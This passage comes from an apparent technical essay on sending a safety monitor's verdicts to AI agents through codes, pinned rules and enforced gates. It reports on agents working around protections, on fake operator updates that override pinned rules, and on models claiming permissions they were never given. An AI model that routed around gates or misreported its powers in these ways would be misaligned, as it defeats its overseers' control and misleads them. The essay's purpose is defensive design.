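An OPC UA receiver responds the same way to the error in every row. It discards the faulty message and asks again, as long as errors are rare enough. If they become too frequent, it gives the application substitute values, which the OPC Foundation sets to binary zero, and a flag showing that something is wrong. A designer who copied this scheme for an agent would have to make zero mean "do not delete", because otherwise the fallback would allow the agent to delete the backups.

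The ten-second stream still isn't strictly fail-safe, because a lost HOLD can leave the agent less restricted than it should be for up to 30 seconds. Suppose the monitor sends a PROCEED at 14:00:00 that is valid for 30 seconds, then detects a fault in the new database. If its next messages are lost, the agent can delete the backups until the old permission expires at 14:00:30.

The program can close most of this gap by asking the monitor for a verdict each time the agent tries to delete something, and accepting a reply to that request only if it arrives quickly. OPC UA works this way. According to the OPC Foundation, the receiver restarts a timer just before it generates each request, so it can detect a late reply using only its own clock. If a verdict is lost, the program blocks that deletion until the next attempt, and earlier permissions no longer apply.

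None of these checks requires a code. A program could attach the same sequence number, expiry time and checksum to the original sentence, and the checksum would detect a missing "Do not" just as reliably. A code helps after the message has passed the checks, because a program can look up HOLD in a table, whereas only a person or a model can work out what the sentence requires.

### A code that the model reads

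The simplest way to use a structured message is to check it and then write "HOLD: delete old_db_backups" into the agent's context window, but this loses much of the benefit. The industrial standard from the IEC (2021) uses a "black channel", in which the two ends perform all the safety checks and nobody has to trust anything in between. For an agent, the part in between includes length caps and the summariser. If the last check happens before the code enters the context window, the summariser can still drop the code afterwards, and no later program will detect the loss.

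Hu measured how often a structured field survives a summary. The notes marked an authorisation as unverified in ordinary prose, in a JSON field (JSON is a common format for structured data) or in bracketed tags. Two stronger models then judged whether the summary kept that status attached to the claim. Each judge labelled 40 risky notes per cell, and the ranges in the table come from their two sets of labels.

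| Summariser | Prose | JSON field | Bracketed tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 10% | 23–35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20–25% | 85–88% | 35–42% |

Switching from prose to JSON would have prevented the loss of the status with one summariser but removed it almost entirely with the other. A model that rewrites text can change or drop a structured field just as it can any other part of the text.

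A model can also misread a code that arrives intact. "HOLD" might mean "wait" or "keep hold of", and a model may treat "CAUTION" as a formality, much as agents ignored the mildest access notice. With only four codes, a tester can try each one thousands of times. But the agent's response also depends on everything else in its context window, so the tester can't cover every case.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary from enforced compliance. An agent that consults a rule voluntarily can skip that step. The paper concludes that prompt instructions make harmful behaviour less likely but don't rule it out, and that only an enforced check gives a verifiable guarantee.

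### Rules stored outside the summary

Some rules have to stay in the prompt because no program can enforce them, but software can still protect them from compaction. Chen tested a method called constraint pinning, which keeps the rule in a separate block, adds it word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains it. Violations fell from 30% to 0% across the seven models. There were also no violations in the larger test of five models, where the upper end of the 95% interval was 1.4%.

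The pinned rule took about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation, and it didn't make the agents refuse legitimate work. On permitted versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, they completed 99% with the pinned rule and 90% when the rule was only in the full conversation. A rule restated on its own may be easier to apply precisely.

Chen also tried to defeat the method, with 60 runs for each attempt. Hiding the relevant rule among 15 others caused no violations, and a notice in a tool result claiming that the rule had been withdrawn led to violations in 2% of runs. The most effective attempt was a recent message that imitated an update from the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules. The agents then broke the rule in 17% of runs. A label stating that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rule only reduced this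 to 10%.

Chen presents the false update as an attack, but an accident could have the same effect. A genuine update meant for another agent, or an old one that arrives twice, would look just as authoritative. A program could reject both by checking the sender and the sequence number, but a model that sees only text has nothing reliable to check. Chen therefore concludes that a full solution needs a channel for the operator's authority outside the text the model reads. Pinning also requires a quotable rule, so it can't protect an unwritten expectation.

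Wang and colleagues tackled the step before pinning, which is finding the rules. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each message from the user and copied any lasting rule into a separate list. The software then attached this list to the summary:

| Type of session | Rules kept by the summary alone | Rules kept by the extractor | Compliance, summary alone | Compliance with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
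| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

In the compliance test, a model chose between two answers, one of which obeyed the rule, so 54% is close to chance. The improvement is large, but choosing the right answer is easier than remembering a rule during hours of work. Even when the researchers attached the correct rule directly, the model chose wrongly in 1.6% to 5.6% of cases. They conclude that keeping a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a system will follow it. The inbox agents that still deleted emails after a reminder support this conclusion.

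The extractor reads only the user's messages, so it would miss an advisory attached to a tool result. A monitor's messages don't need an extractor, because the software that delivers an advisory can already identify its source and pin it without using a model to decide whether it is a rule.

Pinned rules can also accumulate until they no longer fit. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines this problem with an example much like the backup advisory, a ban on deleting release files unless a verification succeeds. In simulated agent setups with too much text to fit, cutting or summarising old text lost rules in 7 of 10 moderately overloaded cases and in all 10 severe ones. Replaying the exact rules every time lost none. Santos-Grueiro recommends reserving space for rules, checking before each call to the model that the complete set fits, and refusing to continue if it doesn't.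 Without that refusal, an overloaded system may silently drop a rule.

A lost rule does not always lead to harm. Santos-Grueiro recorded no unsafe proposals in 90 runs of a separate behaviour test, and therefore treats a missing rule as a fault in the system's state without assuming that the agent will misbehave. In Chen's tasks, the obvious solution always broke the rule, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. This also makes Chen's tasks closer to the situation in which a monitor sends a warning.

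### A code that a gate enforces

A gate can read the monitor's message directly instead of through the agent's context window. Its decision then depends only on the proposed action, the message fields, the last sequence number and the clock, so the tester no longer has to consider how the agent's files, reasoning or task wording might affect it.

Fixed codes allow a short case-by-case analysis of faults, which free text rules out, but only because a program acts on the codes. The gate allows a protected deletion only if every check passes and the code is PROCEED. A fault that makes any check fail leads to a block, which is at least as cautious as whatever the monitor intended. The remaining faults are those that pass every check, such as corruption that happens to produce a matching checksum, and mistakes in the gate itself, such as a slow clock. An engineer can estimate how likely the first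 kind is and test for the second.

The guarantee covers only what the gate can recognise. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) illustrates the limit with three rules for an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. A program can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient by adding up the amounts. It can also block every message after the user withdraws access. But to enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, a model or other classifier must determine whether a text contains personal data, and it can be wrong.

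A gate protecting the backups can easily compare a file path with a list, but it can't easily decide whether an unfamiliar file is a backup. An agent could also run a script that deletes the folder indirectly, so that the command contains no path for the gate to match. Putting the gate in the storage system is safer, with the agent's account denied permission to delete. The storage system then blocks the deletion however the agent attempts it. The Replit agent, by contrast, had a credential that worked on the live database.

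A gate also avoids the shortage of space in the prompt. Nobody knows in advance which action a model will choose, so its prompt has to include every rule that might apply. The gate checks an action after the model has chosen it, so it needs to look up only the rules for that action.

### Explanatory text that can only add restrictions

A gate that blocks without giving a reason can also lead agents to work around it. Without a written rule, the agents that Lim and Neo tested usually got around a file's read-only protection. An agent that can't delete the backups might similarly move them to a temporary folder that the system empties overnight. A short explanation from the monitor could prevent this, so it makes sense to send one with the code.

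The designer then has to make sure that damaged text can't release anything. Let G be the set of actions the gate allows, and A the set of actions the agent is willing to take after reading the text. The agent can carry out only the actions in both:

> possible actions = G ∩ A

Damage to the text can change A in any way but does not affect G. If the explanation loses its "Do not", the agent may try to delete the backups, but the gate still blocks the deletion.

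*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a system with rules of this kind. The system takes measurements inside a language model while the model is writing and can stop the output if they cross a threshold. Each rule can only refuse or end a request, not grant permission or cancel another rule, so adding a rule can only make the policy stricter.

The same logic has a drawback, because removing a restriction can only make the policy looser. Suppose the code protects the old_db_backups folder and the text adds "the copy on the Frankfurt server is a backup too". If truncation removes that sentence, the Frankfurt copy has no protection, since the code doesn't cover it. Damaged text still can't overrule the code, but restrictions stated only in the text can be lost. The code should therefore cover anything the company can't do without.

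| Design | What a tester can check case by case | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the code | Delivery, up to the last program that checks the message | Summaries, the model's reading and its action |
| A gate enforces the code | Whether a fault could release a protected action | Routes around the gate |
| A gate enforces the code and the agent also reads an explanation | Whether a fault could release an action the code forbids | Restrictions that appear only in the explanation |

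### Well-formed messages with the wrong content

A message can pass every check and still be wrong. The draft text of *EN 50159:2026* states that the standard does not protect against misuse by authorised senders, whether deliberate or accidental. If the monitor protects one backup folder and overlooks another, its message will still have a matching checksum and the correct sequence number.

Part of this problem is easy to solve. A strict parser would reject any message with missing fields, including the one that a verifier accepted in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The designer can also have the monitor list what the agent may delete instead of what it must keep. Any folder the monitor omits then stays protected, and somebody has to ask for its release. But if the monitor mistakenly treats the migration as verified and sends PROCEED, no check on the message will catch the mistake.

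A similar objection applies to the agent's own tool calls. In *HALLPERM* (2026), Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models tasks that seemed to need powers their tools didn't officially offer, such as running code outside the sandbox. The models added a risky undocumented setting to fewer than 1% of their calls, but in about 66% of runs their accompanying text claimed or implied a power they hadn't been given. A prompt telling them to use only the documented settings did not reduce these claims.

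Alam and colleagues call this a safety illusion, because a tester who looked only at the format of the calls would find almost nothing wrong. But the result is better evidence of misleading text than of harmful actions. In their main example, the model writes that it has run code outside the sandbox, but nothing in its call would do that, and the server would run the code inside the sandbox as usual. The researchers had also asked for forbidden things in the prompts, and in half the runs they encouraged the model to try anyway.

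The objection is stronger when a valid field can contain almost anything. For example, a valid call to a tool that accepts arbitrary code can erase every backup. Checking the format is therefore useful only if the permitted values limit what the call can do, as when a tool can only delete one folder from a given list.

### Hazards that no code describes

A fixed list of codes can't include a danger that its author never thought of. For example, the monitor might notice that the only key for decrypting the backups is on the old server, which the agent is about to shut down, but the list might have no code for a lost decryption key.

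The code only has to impose a suitable response, though, and doesn't have to describe the danger. The monitor can send HOLD for the shutdown and explain the reason in the text. If the server isn't on the list of targets, the monitor can send STOP for everything. A short list of codes can therefore cover many unforeseen hazards if it includes a general stop, but that stop may block far more than necessary. The monitor might also send CAUTION rather than halt a whole migration over a minor concern, and if the explanation is damaged, the agent learns very little from the code.

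Some restrictions are too specific for any practical list of codes, such as "delete the backups from before March unless the auditors have asked for them". The monitor could block the whole deletion until a person reviews it, or it could state the exception in free text and accept that a fault might remove it. Free text is most useful for unusual cases like this, which are also the hardest to test in advance.

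### The price of blocking by default

A gate that blocks whenever a message is missing will sometimes stop harmless work. A monitor that sends one message every ten seconds sends 8,640 a day. If one in 1,000 goes missing and the gate suspends permission after a single loss, the agent loses permission about nine times a day. If the gate waits for three losses in a row, this should happen about once in 300 years, as long as the losses are independent. Losses often aren't independent, because a crashed monitor sends nothing until somebody restarts it. Tolerating more losses also keeps an old PROCEED in force for longer, so an agent that misses a HOLD can keep working for longer.

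Lost replies disrupt much less work when the gate requires a verdict only for protected actions. An agent that reads, copies and compares records all day may try to delete backups once, so a lost reply delays only that step and the rest of the migration can continue. The disk may still fill up while the monitor is down, but that is easier to repair than lost backups.

Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied gates on a benchmark that lets agents break its policies and then scores the final state of the system. Some forbidden actions silently corrupted that state and made the task impossible to complete, so blocking them raised the success rate as well as safety. Blocking would also help an agent that tried to delete the backups and needed them an hour later. This result doesn't extend to blocks caused by lost messages, because many of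 those blocks stop safe actions.

The designer has to choose what the system does by default when a check is missed. In *Language Model Security Modules*, a short reply can finish before the first planned check, which might come after 64 tokens. Each policy has to state in advance whether the system then denies the request or allows it and records the missed check. A record may be enough for a harmless lookup, but it would not undo a permanent deletion.

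A sudden stop can itself be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes this point about robots. During a migration, the safe response might be to finish the current change and then wait without starting another. A program can do this after a lost message, but somebody has to write and test the steps for each kind of task.

Blocking does not help when the lost message called for action, such as disconnecting a database that is leaking records. A monitor that may have to send such a message needs to be able to close the connection itself.
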